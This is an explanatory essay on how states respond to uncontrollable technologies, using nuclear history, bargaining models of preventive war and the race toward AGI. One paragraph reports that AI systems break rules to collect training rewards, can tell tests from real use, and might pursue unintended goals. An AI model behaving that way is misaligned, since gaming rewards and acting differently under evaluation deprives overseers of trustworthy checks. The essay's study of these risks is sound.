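# How states respond to powerful technologies they cannot yet control

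## What can a state do about a technology it cannot control?

Governments sometimes face a technology that could change who wins wars or which countries dominate, while nobody yet knows how it will develop. They can watch and wait, go to war, or do something in between. Political scientists study these choices under headings such as deterrence, arms races, arms control and preventive war, and most of their evidence comes from nuclear weapons.

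The atomic bomb was an early example of this problem. In August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and for the next four years no other country had the weapon. American officials had seen what one bomb could do to a city, but they could not foresee how soon the Soviet Union would build its own, how much larger bombs might become, or what use they would have once several countries had them. The United States could build faster, offer to share control, threaten, or attack while it was still ahead, and each option had advocates.

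Artificial intelligence (AI) has raised this question again. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. A single system could draft a contract, repair a program and plan a supply convoy as well as a trained professional. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than people at nearly all such tasks. It might, for example, discover in weeks what would take a national laboratory decades. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that many people now expect AGI within a decade and a few think it has already arrived. Some writers believe the first state to reach superintelligence could take over the world. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government programme to develop AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project,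 the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb.

### What "cannot control" means

A government may be unable to stop the technology's spread, predict its effects, or operate it safely. It can have any one of these problems without the others.

In 1945, the obvious worry was that nuclear weapons would spread. The physics was public and Soviet spies had already infiltrated the Manhattan Project, so the American lead was bound to end. A state in this position may understand its own device perfectly well and still be unable to stop others from building one. Some analysts expect AI to spread in the same way, and Rendall and colleagues cite the view that espionage would make any country's advantage short-lived.

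Prediction is harder with AI than it was with the bomb. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contains differing forecasts even of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Miles Brundage, a specialist in AI policy, forecasts that by 2027 AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer work. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, does not expect AGI before the 2030s. They differ partly because Mueller reserves the term for AI that can also improve itself without human help. The effects of AGI are no easier to predict. Mueller lists four powers that enthusiasts have promised its first owner: attacks that nobody could defend against, defences that would stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive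 economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics. James Fearon, another political scientist in the collection, doubts that AGI would free any country from the danger of nuclear retaliation.

There is also no agreed way to measure who is ahead. Governments can count aircraft and missiles, but AI is hard to count, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two rival governments could therefore each conclude that they would win a war against the other.

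A bomb can go off by accident, but it has no goals. Rendall and colleagues fear that advanced AI might pursue goals its makers never meant to give it, which researchers call misalignment. They note that AI systems already break rules to collect the rewards used in training, and that the most advanced ones can often tell a test from real use. Researchers disagree about how serious misalignment will become. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

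How a government should respond depends on what it fears. A government that fears the spread of a technology has a motive to slow its rivals, while one that fears nobody can operate the technology safely has a motive to slow everyone, including itself. Racing addresses the fear of being overtaken but makes accidents more likely, because a government in a hurry will be tempted to skimp on safety. Sabotage also leaves the safety problem unsolved. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a world in which countries hold each other back by threatening to wreck each other's AI projects, and concludes that misalignment would remain a danger even if the threats kept the peace between states.

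### From waiting to war

Karl Mueller's *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2025) offers one typology of responses. Mueller asks how American or Chinese leaders would react if the other side seemed about to win the race to AGI. The paper concentrates on preventive actions (steps to undermine the rival's programme) and uses the history of power shifts and nuclear proliferation to work out what would drive leaders to attack. Mueller also asks what the winner would do when challengers appeared. A leading state may also be tempted to attack to keep its lead.

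A fuller list has to include the peaceful options as well. The one below runs from mild to violent.

| Response | What the government does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Lets others go first and copies what works | A country buys a proven weapon years after its inventor |
| Gather intelligence | Finds out how far the rival has got | American aircraft collected fallout from the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 |
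| Race | Tries to get there first or stay ahead | The Manhattan Project began in fear of a German bomb |
| Deny inputs | Keeps materials, machines or skills from the rival | Controls on exports of advanced computer chips |
| Negotiate | Trades limits on itself for limits on others | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 |
| Deter | Makes the rival expect failure or heavy costs | A threat to answer a nuclear attack in kind |
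| Sabotage | Damages the rival's project covertly or deniably | Cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme |
| Strike | Openly attacks particular sites | Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 |
| Go to war | Sets out to defeat or overthrow the rival | The invasion of Iraq in 2003, which Washington justified largely by Iraq's supposed weapons programmes |

The order reflects how violent each act is, but a less violent act can still be more dangerous. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in Paris for 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, which harms nobody physically. The moderator ruled that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, home to the world's most advanced chip factories. One moderator's judgement in a game doesn't measure the real odds, but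 a country that has lost its supply of something vital could plausibly try to take it by force.

A state can choose to wait as a deliberate strategy. In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller raises the possibility that China's leaders would let American firms reach AGI first, trusting that China could make better use of it. Attacking those firms would then harm China's own interests, and espionage would serve them far better. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a similar approach for the United States. The country would make its AI industry harder to cripple and prepare counters to rivals' AI-enabled forces, so that it could live with whatever course the technology took. It would not try to win the race or slow it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also calls for resilience, along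 with mutual restraint and assurances between the rivals.

The categories overlap at the violent end. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes how sabotage of an AI project might start with a computer intrusion or "model poisoning", the corruption of a system's training, and end with the destruction of data centres or chip supplies. Somewhere along that scale, covert damage becomes an open strike. Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues includes the assassination and coercion of researchers among the possible methods.

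### Deterrence and attack

A state deters a rival from acting by making it expect that the act will fail or do it more harm than good. Deterrence by punishment relies on the threat of retaliation, as when a government warns that it will answer an attack on its cities by attacking the aggressor's. Deterrence by denial makes success unlikely, for instance by spreading computing across many guarded sites so that no single raid could stop the work. Keeping chips from a rival is denial in another sense, because it slows the rival whether or not it plans to attack anyone.

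Small and secret attacks are hard to deter through either retaliation or denial. A state can't retaliate unless it knows who attacked it, so a government that expects its cyberattack to stay hidden has little reason to fear threats. Denial, as Mueller explains in Kreps and colleagues, works only if the attacker must give up or risk something to make an attempt. When an attempt takes almost no effort or risk, a rival may try even if success is very unlikely.

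Punishment between nuclear powers depends on second-strike forces, which can retaliate after absorbing an attack. Missile submarines are the usual example, since an enemy would have to find and destroy all of them at once. One of the main fears about superintelligence is that it could do this. Fearon thinks a disarming strike against well-prepared forces would remain too uncertain to attempt, because the defender can use decoys and move unpredictably, and the attacker can never rehearse the operation under real conditions. Mueller, also in Kreps and colleagues, replies that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thought its deterrent was about to fail might still attack.

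An attack in those circumstances could be preventive or pre-emptive. A preventive attack aims to keep a rival that is not about to strike from becoming stronger. Israel's 1981 raid on the Iraqi reactor was preventive, because Iraq was years away from a bomb. In a pre-emptive attack, the attacker believes the rival is about to strike. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt's air force in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai, though historians still argue about whether Egypt was going to attack. Pre-emptive war may be legal, but preventive war usually is not. A preventive attacker is also harder to reassure, because a rising state has no sure way to commit to not using its future strength, which theorists call the commitment problem.

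Mueller's definition of preventive attack in Kreps and colleagues is deliberately loose and includes cyberattacks and sabotage as well as bombing. Governments look much quicker to use force if a computer virus in a uranium plant counts as an attack than if only air raids and invasions do.

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so two governments that want only safety can still frighten each other. A missile shield protects its owner's cities, but it would also let the owner attack with less fear of retaliation, so a neighbour may respond by building more missiles. Some precautions have less of this effect. Mueller observes in Kreps and colleagues that a well-protected AI industry gives a state little extra power to attack, whereas the forces needed for retaliation could just as well be used to strike first.

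Dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, make it harder for states to read each other's intentions. A reactor that supplies a city with electricity can also make plutonium for bombs. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the closing essay of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, consider AI a much worse case. Nuclear work needs visible plants and is a small part of the economy, while military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. Inspectors checking military AI would have to look into a country's commercial and military secrets.

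### What it means to turn to something first

"First" can mean first in time, in preference or in actual use. A president who learns that a rival is building a secret weapons plant might order more satellite photographs that afternoon, want to bomb the plant, and approve a cyberattack after six months of argument with the generals. In this case, intelligence gathering comes first in time, a strike comes first in preference, and sabotage is the first form of force the government uses. Across many such cases, the response that comes first in actual use is the one governments carry out most often.

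Each sense needs its own evidence. Historians can often reconstruct the order of events, but easy, reversible steps will nearly always come early, whatever leaders want. Preferences show up in private records and, less reliably, in exercises, where participants do not have to live with the consequences of a war. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a series of exercises in which participants advised the US government after the appearance of an AGI. Those who thought that AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. The advice also depended on how much time participants thought they had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI.

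Evidence of actual use seems the most reliable, since it concerns what governments did. But the record is lopsided, because bombing raids make the news while some sabotage never comes to light. And when deterrence succeeds, there is no attack to count.

Most of this record concerns nuclear weapons, which are only a partial guide to other technologies. In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller finds precedents for nearly every method of attacking an AI programme in what governments did, or considered doing, to states that were developing nuclear weapons. But the countries whose nuclear sites foreign aircraft have bombed, including Iraq, Syria and Iran, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the leaders in AI, the United States and China, both do. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either one going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They accept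 that leaders might still risk it, as American leaders did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, if the alternative were a rival with a decisive advantage.

After Hiroshima nobody could doubt that the bomb worked, but superintelligence does not yet exist. Rendall and colleagues suspect that many policymakers will dismiss it as science fiction, which would make both preventive war and careful preparation less likely. According to Mueller's paper for RAND, uncertainty might make the pressure to act especially strong, or it might make leaders unwilling to take a great risk against a danger whose size and date they cannot judge. The nuclear record offers the least guidance on safe operation, because governments have feared accidents with their own bombs but have never had to consider whether a bomb might act against its owner.

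## Why would a state attack to stop a rival's new technology?

In *Preventive War*, Jack Levy sums up the logic of a preventive attack as "better now than later" and treats the particular quarrel between the two sides as secondary to the change in their relative power. New technology can make that change unusually fast. A weapons project may shift each side's odds of winning a war within a year or two, while economic growth usually takes decades to do so.

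But this explanation doesn't show why the two states would fail to make a deal. A rising state has good reason to fear an attack while it is still weak, so it should offer its worried rival concessions worth more than a war. The rival should accept them, because wars are expensive and can go wrong. Much of the theory of preventive war is about why the two sides sometimes fail to reach this bargain.

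### Why wars need explaining

James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that whatever division of land or influence a war produces, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand and keep their soldiers alive. A government's belief that it would gain from a war therefore can't explain the war by itself, because a settlement could have given it the same gain without the fighting.

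In Fearon's illustration, two players can agree on how to split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for it, with an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose the prize is worth 1, state A wins a war against state B with probability p, and the war costs A an amount a and B an amount b. A would rather accept any share above p − a than fight, and B would rather settle than fight if A's share is below p + b. The range between these limits is a + b, the combined cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

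The argument assumes that the two sides can divide the prize and that neither likes risking its survival. Some prizes do seem indivisible. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over the Spanish throne, which only one person could hold. Fearon considers indivisibility a weak explanation for most wars because governments can usually compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere.

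Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders had good intelligence on Russian weaknesses and knew how much their own army had improved. The Russians thought Japan was weak and refused to make concessions. As Fearon explains, Japan could not correct this mistake by talking. The Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and an explanation of how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia to stop it. A government with a secret weapon is in the same position, because its rival may underestimate it unless it proves its strength, which may give the secret away.

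### The commitment problem

Even governments with no secrets from each other may be unable to make a lasting deal, because nobody can force a rising state to honor it once that state is stronger. Fearon considers this commitment problem the real cause of preventive war between rational states.

In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of the Russian army. Russia could in principle have calmed them by promising not to push too hard in the Balkans, where its ambitions threatened Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Fearon argues that such a promise wasn't worth proposing because it was so obviously unenforceable. Once Russia was stronger, Austria-Hungary would have had to give way in the Balkans, which would have tempted Russia to push even if it had never wanted to conquer anyone.

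A declining state may attack because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear invasion. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of much of the Gulf's oil would have let it put pressure on the American economy. By the same reasoning, a government might want to stop a rival's new technology even if it were sure the rival would never use it in a war.

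*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains why large, rapid shifts in power can cause wars that slow ones do not. A rising state can hand over only so much to its rival in any one year. If the rival stands to lose more than that, the rising state has to promise the rest for later years, when it will be strong enough to break its promises. Powell finds the same mechanism in disputes over strategic territory. A state that gives up a mountain pass to keep the peace also becomes easier to attack, so it may prefer to fight before handing it over.

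Better information about a rival's aims does not always prevent war. Powell points to the 1930s, when Britain made concessions to Germany while still unsure what Hitler wanted. As the British became more certain of his aims, they became more willing to fight, because they concluded that no concession they could accept would satisfy him.

### A worked example

Two states divide a prize worth 1 a year, such as the revenue from a disputed region. Each values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's (the discount factor, d), so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. One of the states is declining. It would win a war today with probability p = 0.7, but its rival is about to finish a new weapon that will cut this probability to p′ = 0.4 from next year. The winner of a war keeps the prize for good, and fighting costs the declining state c.

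Attacking now is worth 0.7 × 10 − c, or 7 − c. The value of waiting depends on what the rival offers. Suppose that it concedes the whole prize this year, which is the most it can do. From next year it concedes only enough to make fighting pointless, which is the value of a war at the new odds, 4 − c. If c is above 4, a war would not be worth fighting at all and the rival need concede nothing. The declining state attacks if

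p/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d × max(0, p′/(1 − d) − c).

With c = 1, attacking is worth 6 and waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so the declining state attacks. As c rises, the state still prefers war until c reaches 6, where both options are worth 1, and it waits if c is any higher.

| Cost of war (c) | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting | Choice if the shift is certain | Attacks if the chance of a shift exceeds |
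|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3.7 | Attack | 0.15 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.9 | Attack | 0.22 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | Attack | 0.44 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | Tie | Never attacks |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | Wait | Never attacks |

The last column allows for a weapon that might not work. It succeeds with probability q, and if it fails, the odds of a war stay at 0.7 permanently. With c = 1, waiting is then worth 1 + 0.9 × (6 − 3q), which falls below 6 once q passes about 0.15. A one-in-six chance that the rival's project will succeed is therefore enough to justify a war. At c = 3 the threshold is about 0.22. These figures assume that the declining state knows the odds, which are hard for a government to estimate when the technology is untried.

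As Powell's argument implies, the speed of the shift matters in the example. If the declining state's chance of victory fell by three percentage points a year for ten years instead of by 30 points at once, then with c = 1 the rival could compensate it for each year's loss out of that year's prize, and the declining state would never attack. Patience makes an attack more likely. A less patient declining state, which valued next year's income at only half of this year's, would expect 0.4 from a war and at least 1 from waiting, so it would wait.

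The example's result depends partly on letting the rising state dictate terms after the shift. Powell instead calculates the most that a rising state could credibly promise, which is everything except what it could win by fighting. If war costs each side 1, the rising state could get 5 by fighting next year, so it can promise its rival the other 5. Its best credible offer is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 to the rival, less than the 6 the rival could get by attacking, so war still happens. But if war costs each side 3, the best credible offer rises to 7.3 and the value of attacking falls to 4. A peaceful deal then exists, if the two governments can agree on it. When the rising state makes its best credible offer, war is unavoidable only if c, the cost of war to each side, is below about 1.3.

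So the cost of war, c, does most to restrain a worried state. A c of 6 equals six years of the entire prize. Few raids on a weaker country would cost nearly that much, but nuclear retaliation would cost far more. In the example, a state that expected such retaliation would wait even if it were certain to fall behind, but a state that thought its rival could no longer retaliate would face a low c and be strongly tempted to attack.

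### When the rival can hide its project

Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid power shifts come from a decision to arm, whereas the worked example takes the new weapon's arrival as given. Because arming is a choice, the threat of attack may persuade a government not to build the weapon.

If everyone can see a weapons project, the threat of attack deters a state from starting one. The state knows that its rival would attack before the weapon was ready, so it would pay for the project and gain nothing. Because the state doesn't build, the rival has no reason to attack. There is also no war if the weapon would cost more than it is worth, because nobody builds it. And if a preventive war would hurt the rival more than the weapon would, the state builds the weapon and the rival puts up with it.

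Secrecy changes this, because a state that can hide its project may hope to finish before anyone notices. Its rival knows this and may attack on suspicion alone. In an invented example, the prize is worth 100. A state spends 10 to build the weapon, which transfers 40 from the rival to its owner. The rival spends 20 if it fights a preventive war. Its spies discover a real project half the time and never report one that doesn't exist.

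If the rival always trusted a clean intelligence report, the state would gain by cheating, since a half chance of gaining 40 is worth more than 10. If the state always cheated, the rival would always attack, and the state would waste its money by cheating. Both sides therefore have to be unpredictable. In the balance given by Debs and Monteiro's formulas, the state builds in two cases out of three. The rival attacks whenever it finds a project, and half the time when it finds nothing.

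Each side is responding reasonably to the other. A rival whose spies have found nothing still sees a 50 percent chance of a hidden project. If it ignored the danger, it would lose 20 on average, the same as it would lose by going to war. The builder has a one-in-four chance of escaping both detection and attack. That chance is worth 10, the same as what it gives up to build the weapon. War breaks out in two-thirds of cases, and a quarter of these wars are against a state that was not building anything.

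Debs and Monteiro's most surprising result is that more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit a state that has no programme. An attack is more effective if it keeps the target from trying again for longer. In the simple example, stopping a programme for ten years instead of two has the same effect as lowering the cost of war. If that cost falls from 20 to 10, the rival is willing to attack on weaker suspicion, and the state responds by building in 40 percent of cases instead of 67 percent. But the rival still attacks half the time when it has found nothing, because attacking less often would make cheating worthwhile again. The overall chance of war falls only to 60 percent, and half of the wars are now mistakes.

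Better intelligence makes both war and mistakes less likely. In the same example, once spies can find at least three-quarters of real projects, the threat of attack deters cheating and there is no war. Investing in detection therefore looks much safer than investing in better bombs, at least for a government that wants to avoid attacking by mistake. Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the United States attacked over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

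A worried state can sometimes keep the peace by paying its rival not to build. Debs and Monteiro consider such payments in a longer version of the model, in which the two states deal with each other indefinitely. The payments make attacking more tempting, because a successful attack would stop the programme for a time without any payment. If the necessary payment is larger than the cost of war spread over the years of safety that war would bring, the arrangement collapses. This can happen even when both governments care a great deal about the future.

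### Containment short of war

The worried state in Debs and Monteiro's model can only go to war or make a peaceful offer. Real governments can also restrict trade, support a rival's neighbours or sabotage a laboratory, and they may learn something about the rival from these milder measures.

A rising state with hostile plans has a reason to behave well until it is strong. A friendly one will behave well too, so the conventional view is that a rising state's good behaviour reveals little about its intentions. Yoder tests this view in *The Uncertainty of Decline*. In *Hedging for Better Bets*, Yoder (2019) argues that a declining state can learn more through limited containment, which restrains its rival somewhat without starting a war. A hostile rival then gains less from pretending, because good behaviour no longer brings it complete freedom to grow. It becomes more likely to show its aims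 early, and a rival that goes on cooperating is more likely to be sincere.

In Yoder's model, this evidence is enough to keep the declining state from going to war, even when the coming power shift is large. Preventive war is rational only against a rival whose goals are known to conflict with the declining state's. The drawback is that two countries whose goals don't conflict will still compete to some extent, because containment has to begin before anyone knows whether it is necessary.

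In *Putting Yourself Out There*, Schram and Yoder model a declining state that can choose any response between doing nothing and full-scale war. In their model, the option of a small response prevents war altogether, and the rising state can prove its good intentions by limiting its own expansion. They conclude that mistaken preventive wars should be much less common than writers such as Debs and Monteiro suggest.

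The two models differ, however, in what a state can observe about its rival. In Schram and Yoder's model, the declining state can see what its rival is doing and is unsure only of the rival's motives, so it can match its response to the size of the threat. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the project itself may be invisible, so a rival can't reassure others through restraint if they can't distinguish it from successful concealment. Which model fits a new technology better probably depends on how easy the technology is to observe, since a laboratory is much easier to hide than a shipyard full of battleships.

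Limited attacks can also backfire. Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, uses "hassling" to mean sabotage, small air strikes and similar efforts to slow a rival's growth without a full war. Schram finds that a state that gets better at hassling can end up worse off. Its rival expects a raid instead of an invasion, so it pushes its programme further and may provoke an invasion after all. In Schram's reading, the four-day American bombing campaign against Iraq in 1998 may have encouraged Saddam Hussein to take the risks that ended in the 2003 invasion.

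### Do governments behave this way?

The theory is hard to test on historical cases because nobody can measure how much a past leader cared about the future. Tingley therefore tested Fearon's model in the laboratory in *The Dark Side of the Future*. Pairs of players repeatedly divided a resource, with money at stake. One player proposed a split, and if the other refused, both paid a cost and a lottery awarded the whole resource to one of them. The proposer's odds in the lottery improved as the game went on, and Tingley varied the chance that the game would continue.

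A higher chance of further rounds led to more costly breakdowns, especially among players who had become familiar with the game. The theory predicts this, because a declining player has more to lose from waiting when the future is longer. But the result contradicts the well-known claim that people treat each other better when they expect to meet again. The experiment supports the theory's account of the incentives, but the players risked only a few dollars, so it is weak evidence of how a president would act if a city were at risk.

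Bell and Johnson looked for the same pattern in real conflicts in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015). They built a statistical model to estimate how powerful each state could expect to become, because earlier researchers had mostly had to rely on states' existing power. When a state's expected chance of winning a future war rose, other states became more likely to start a war against it. This is the most direct statistical support for the theory, though the researchers' forecasts may differ from what leaders believed at the time. Such measures are also likely to miss secret weapons.

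Fearon quotes A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000), which covers cases from ancient Greece to the crises of the Cold War, argues that major wars usually begin when the strongest military power believes it is about to enter a deep and unavoidable decline. On this account, German leaders chose to fight in both world wars before Russia could overtake Germany.

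Copeland's cases show that fear of decline has accompanied many of the worst wars. But we can't tell from them how often such fear leads to war, because his study concentrates on wars and crises and leaves out most declines that led to neither. Even in the German case, Fearon doubts that fear of decline alone was enough to cause war. Germany's leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the July 1914 crisis that Russia would back down. Their fear of Russia's growth made them more willing to risk war, but misjudgement and secrecy also helped cause it.

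Many power shifts end peacefully, and several theorists have tried to explain why. Thomas Chadefaux shows that, when both sides have full information, a power shift never causes war if they can bargain over the sources of power themselves. A rising state can abandon a weapons programme or accept a demilitarised zone, so that its rival has no future strength to fear. This leaves the question of why such bargains are sometimes too difficult to make or require too great a sacrifice. With a new technology, one likely reason is that the rising state would have to give up civilian benefits as well as a weapon.

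Governments may also fail to foresee a shift in power, although most models assume that they will foresee it. Bas and Schub drop this assumption in *Peaceful Uncertainty*, where states must estimate future power from past and present strength. The commitment problem still causes wars, but fewer than in models where governments can foresee the change. Erik Gartzke goes further in *War Is in the Error Term*, arguing that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute ended in fighting is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If Gartzke is right, the theory can be used to identify dangerous situations but can't be used to predict which of them will lead to war.

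Pre-emptive war appears to be much rarer than preventive war. Fearon compares pre-emption to the problem of two gunslingers who would both prefer to live in peace but can't trust each other not to shoot first. In his model, no peace can hold once the advantage of striking first (how much likelier a state is to win if it attacks than if it waits to be attacked) exceeds the two sides' combined losses from war. That takes an enormous advantage, and a state that strikes first may also lose allies and sympathy.

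Dan Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) found only three such wars since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. The count depends on how one interprets leaders' motives, and Copeland classes the First World War, which is on Reiter's list, as a preventive war. German leaders had worried for years about how strong the Russian army would be by 1917, and in the last days of July 1914 they also worried about the Russian troops already mobilising.

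## Does not understanding a technology make war more likely or less?

Most models of preventive war assume that governments know the odds, but they may not when a technology is unfamiliar. A government may also be ignorant of several things, which affect the case for war in different ways.

A government may not know what a technology can do. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, losing the race to build it would be a disaster. Otherwise, the loser would have much less reason to start a war.

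A government may understand a weapon but not know how close a rival is to building it. Well before they built an atomic bomb, American physicists had a fair idea of what it would do, but they did not learn how little progress Germany had made until Allied investigators captured German research papers in late 1944. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, and her colleagues observe that progress in AI lies mostly in datasets, private code and computing clusters, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge.

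A state can know how far a rival has progressed without knowing what the rival intends. Spies who stole the complete design of an AI system would learn what their rival had built, but not whether it planned to use the system in a war. Kreps adds that companies lead much of the most advanced work and may have different aims from their governments. A president could sincerely promise restraint without knowing what the country's laboratories were about to release.

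### Fear, ignorance and confusion

In "Uncertain about Uncertainty" (2007), the political scientist Brian Rathbun shows that scholars of international relations mean different things by "uncertainty" and therefore expect different behaviour from states. For realists, who hold that states must protect themselves because no higher authority will, uncertainty means fear. Nobody can be sure what another state will want in ten years, so a prudent government prepares for the worst.

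Rationalists such as Fearon use "uncertainty" to mean ignorance of facts that a rival has reasons to hide. A government begins with its best estimate of those facts and revises it when the rival does something a bluffer would be unwilling to do.

Cognitive theorists take uncertainty to mean confusion. Leaders have too much information, much of it contradictory, and they interpret it using historical analogies and their existing beliefs. Rathbun also describes a constructivist view, in which shared ideas determine what the facts mean. Americans, for instance, fear North Korea's nuclear arsenal but not Britain's, which is much larger.

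Suppose a rival doubles its computing power and says the new machines are for medical research. A realist would expect the government to expand its own computing power, whatever the explanation. A rationalist would expect it to look for evidence, such as whether the rival lets foreign scientists use the machines. A cognitive theorist would expect officials looking at the same satellite photographs to see a military programme if they already distrusted the rival, and hospitals if they were more trusting. Better intelligence would help in the rationalist's case. It would do little in the realist's case, where the government fears what the rival might do in the distant future, and in the cognitive theorist's case officials might misread the new intelligence too.

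Uncertainty made Ukraine more cautious in late 2021, although realists and rationalists often expect it to make states more aggressive. As Russian troops gathered near the border, the Ukrainian government did not mobilise its army and publicly played down American warnings. It did not know whether Russia was planning an invasion, a coup or a limited offensive in the east, or how much help the West would send. Mobilisation would have helped against an invasion, but it could have made a coup easier by causing panic and damaging the economy. President Volodymyr Zelensky later told the Washington Post that warning the public would have cost the country $7 billion a month.

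A weak country has more reason than a strong one to avoid provoking its neighbour, so the United States or China might behave differently in a similar position. But even a powerful government may hesitate when it can't tell which action would help. Bombing a rival's data centres would achieve little, for example, if the rival had already copied its best AI system to another site.

Uncertainty accompanies peace as well as war, as Gartzke points out in *War Is in the Error Term*, so we can't predict either from uncertainty alone. A better guide is how leaders compare an option they understand with one they don't.

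### When the odds are unknown

Risk is uncertainty with known odds, as in roulette, while ambiguity is uncertainty with unknown odds. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who worked on plans for nuclear war, showed in 1961 that people treat the two differently.

Ellsberg imagined an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather win $100 for drawing a red ball than for drawing a black one. But if a yellow ball also wins in both bets, most people would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. No single estimate of the number of black balls justifies both choices, because the first makes sense only if there are fewer than 30 and the second only if there are more than 30. People seem to be choosing whichever bet has known odds (30 in 90 the first time and 60 in 90 the second), a preference economists call ambiguity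 aversion.

Ambiguity aversion can make war more or less likely, depending on whether attacking or waiting seems more ambiguous. In the earlier example, a declining state must decide whether to attack before its rival finishes a new weapon. If the state can't settle on one estimate, it may judge each option by the least favourable estimate it finds plausible. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this rule a formal basis in 1989. The table applies it to the example, in which one year's prize is worth 1.

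| What the government believes | Value of attacking, at worst | Value of waiting, at worst | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon has a 10% chance of working; war costs 1 | 6 | 6.13 | Wait |
| The chance is somewhere from 5% to 40%; war costs 1 | 6 | 5.32 | Attack |
| The weapon has a 30% chance of working; war costs 1 | 6 | 5.59 | Attack |
| The chance is 30%; war costs somewhere from 1 to 6 | 1 | 1.63 | Wait |

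Uncertainty about the rival's weapon makes a patient government attack (first two rows), while uncertainty about the cost of war makes an aggressive one wait (last two rows). A real government is probably uncertain about both. If its uncertainty spans the full ranges in the table, it waits, because waiting is worth at least 1.54 and attacking might be worth only 1. If the highest plausible cost of war is 3 instead of 6, it attacks.

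This may help to explain why a mysterious weapons programme is more likely to provoke an attack on a country that can't hit back hard. An air raid on such a country is a familiar operation with fairly predictable consequences, while the programme could lead to almost anything. When the country is a nuclear power, the consequences of an attack are harder to predict than those of the programme.

The rule is deliberately pessimistic, and people do not always follow it. In "Ambiguity Attitudes" (2015), Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen reviewed the experiments and found that people facing a likely loss often prefer the option with unknown odds. A leader who expected to lose a competition anyway might prefer such an option because it left some hope.

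Waiting also leaves a government free to attack later, whereas an attack can't be undone. Economists call the benefit of postponing an irreversible decision option value. In the third row of the table, the government learns whether the weapon works only when it is too late to stop it, so waiting is worth 5.59, less than the 6 it would get by attacking at once. If the government could find out in time and attack only if necessary, waiting would be worth 6.28. Waiting is therefore better as long as the chance of finding out too late is below about 40 percent.

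A government that doesn't understand a technology has good reason to wait if the technology is developing slowly and the government expects to learn more about it. But an opportunity to attack can disappear for good. If a breakthrough could come without warning, a government might decide that waiting for better evidence is too risky.

### Gambling to avoid a loss

The calculations so far assume that a loss and a gain of the same size matter equally. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found otherwise in "Prospect Theory" (1979). They asked 95 people to choose between a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds, about a month's income for a family, and an 80 percent chance of 4,000. The gamble was worth more on average (3,200), but 80 percent of them took the certain sum. When the same amounts were losses, 92 percent chose the gamble, which gave them a 20 percent chance of losing nothing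 but would cost them more on average.

Whether people see an outcome as a loss can depend on how it is described. In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman told students that a disease would kill 600 people. Of the 152 students who read about lives saved, 72 percent preferred a programme that would save 200 people for certain to one with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, and 78 percent of them preferred the gamble.

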